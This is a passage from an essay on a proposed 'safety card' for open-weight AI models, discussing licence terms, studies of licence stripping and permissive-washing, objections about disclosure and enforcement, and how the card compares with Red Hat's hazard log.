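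Some developers avoid this conflict by making the policy part of the licence. Meta does so for Llama, and Google did so for earlier Gemma models through its *Gemma Terms of Use*. Chae and colleagues offer a revised Apache licence with Meta's Llama 4 policy attached. Under this licence, the developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously broke the policy, and anyone who published a modified model would have to state in its card that they had changed it.

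The draft requires people who republish a model to keep the attribution notices from the original card, but not the safety information. The hobbyist in the earlier example could delete every warning and still comply with the licence, as long as the new card credited the original developer and disclosed the change. A clause requiring people to keep the heritage section with every modified version would do more to prevent the loss of documentation.

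A recent release also suggests that developers will be hard to persuade. In April 2026, three months after the survey, Google released Gemma 4 under the ordinary Apache licence. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as freeing developers from "prescriptive terms of service". Google had counted more than 100,000 variants of its Gemma models by then, so the decision affects many people.

Many developers don't follow the existing licences. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in about 15% of the steps from a parent model to a model derived from it, usually toward fewer restrictions. Developers most often replaced the old Gemma licence with Apache or MIT, neither of which contains its limits on use. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses by switching to a more permissive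 licence.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked models labelled with Apache or similar licences, which require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. Only 4.2% of the models included the full text, and only 5.75% of the applications built on models with the proper notices kept those notices. A safety card is much longer than a copyright notice and takes more work to update, so a licence alone probably won't keep it attached to a model.

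### Objections to the safety card

Chae and colleagues cite a 2011 article by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argued that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform consumers, cost a lot to produce and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that the readers of a safety card are more technically skilled than ordinary consumers. They add that voluntary disclosure could head off stricter regulation, and that a card should be detailed enough to alert readers without overwhelming them.

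The reply about skilled readers is plausible for a bank with its own AI team, but less so for a small toymaker or the many hobbyists who modify models. It is also an assumption. Bhat and colleagues studied people who write and maintain cards, and Liang and colleagues counted downloads, but neither group tested whether a downstream developer who reads about a danger chooses a different model or adds a guardrail.

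The template has more than 100 boxes and blanks. Liang and colleagues needed 40 minutes for a detailed card, but this one would probably take longer because many of its fields require new tests. A one-page summary of the base model, the worst failure rates and the untested uses would suit a busy reader better, with the full form available for those who want it.

A second objection is that developers will make themselves look good. Chae and colleagues respond that selective disclosure is harder to sustain when the card, policy and licence have to be consistent. But one company usually writes all three, so they can be consistent and still false. Their suggestion of outside audits and community testing is much better, and open weights make it practical. Anyone with suitable computers can download the storytelling model and check whether it refuses 95% of direct requests, while outsiders often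 can't run such a check on a closed company's internal model.

Outsiders would have more trouble checking the heritage section, which Chae and colleagues consider the most important. A tester can measure a refusal rate from the model's answers, but can't reliably tell from them which model wrote the training data or how much of the feedback was checked by people.

Critics also doubt that anyone could enforce these rules against thousands of people in different countries. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits will rarely work. They suggest instead making people acknowledge the safety information before downloading, letting users report misuse, giving well-documented models more prominence, and removing models that people repeatedly misuse.

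Hugging Face is well placed to do some of this because so many developers publish there. It could refuse to list a modified model until the uploader names the parent model and states whether anyone has repeated the safety tests. When Bhat and colleagues did their study, the site offered guidance on writing cards but didn't check their content. Only one of the 50 Hugging Face cards in their sample discussed ethics or bias, which suggests that guidance alone has little effect.

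Removing a model works less well because people keep the copies they have already downloaded. Kale and colleagues note that platforms mostly act after someone flags a harmful model. Some platforms also block files that exactly match known harmful ones, but a small change to the model avoids a match.

### What the safety card and the hazard log each record

The safety card and Red Hat's hazard log would help the toymaker at different times. Before choosing a model, the toymaker could use the safety card to find out where the model came from, how its developer tested it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Red Hat's format has a place for the origin of the data and the exact model versions, but not for which AI scored the answers during training or how much of that scoring people checked.

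Suppose a parent reports six months later that the bear explains how to light matches when a child asks for a story about a campfire. With a hazard log, the toymaker could follow the problem from its numbered entry to the repair. The safety card has fields for known failures, a contact and the date of the next review, but none for tracking a single problem this way.

The heritage section could make such a log more useful for open-weight models. If the developer of a base model discovered the campfire problem, a search of other models' safety cards would find those that named the base model as a parent, much as a bill of materials helps a company find products containing Log4j. Each developer would still have to test its own model, because fine-tuning might have removed the problem or made it worse. The search would miss models whose cards omitted the parent's name.
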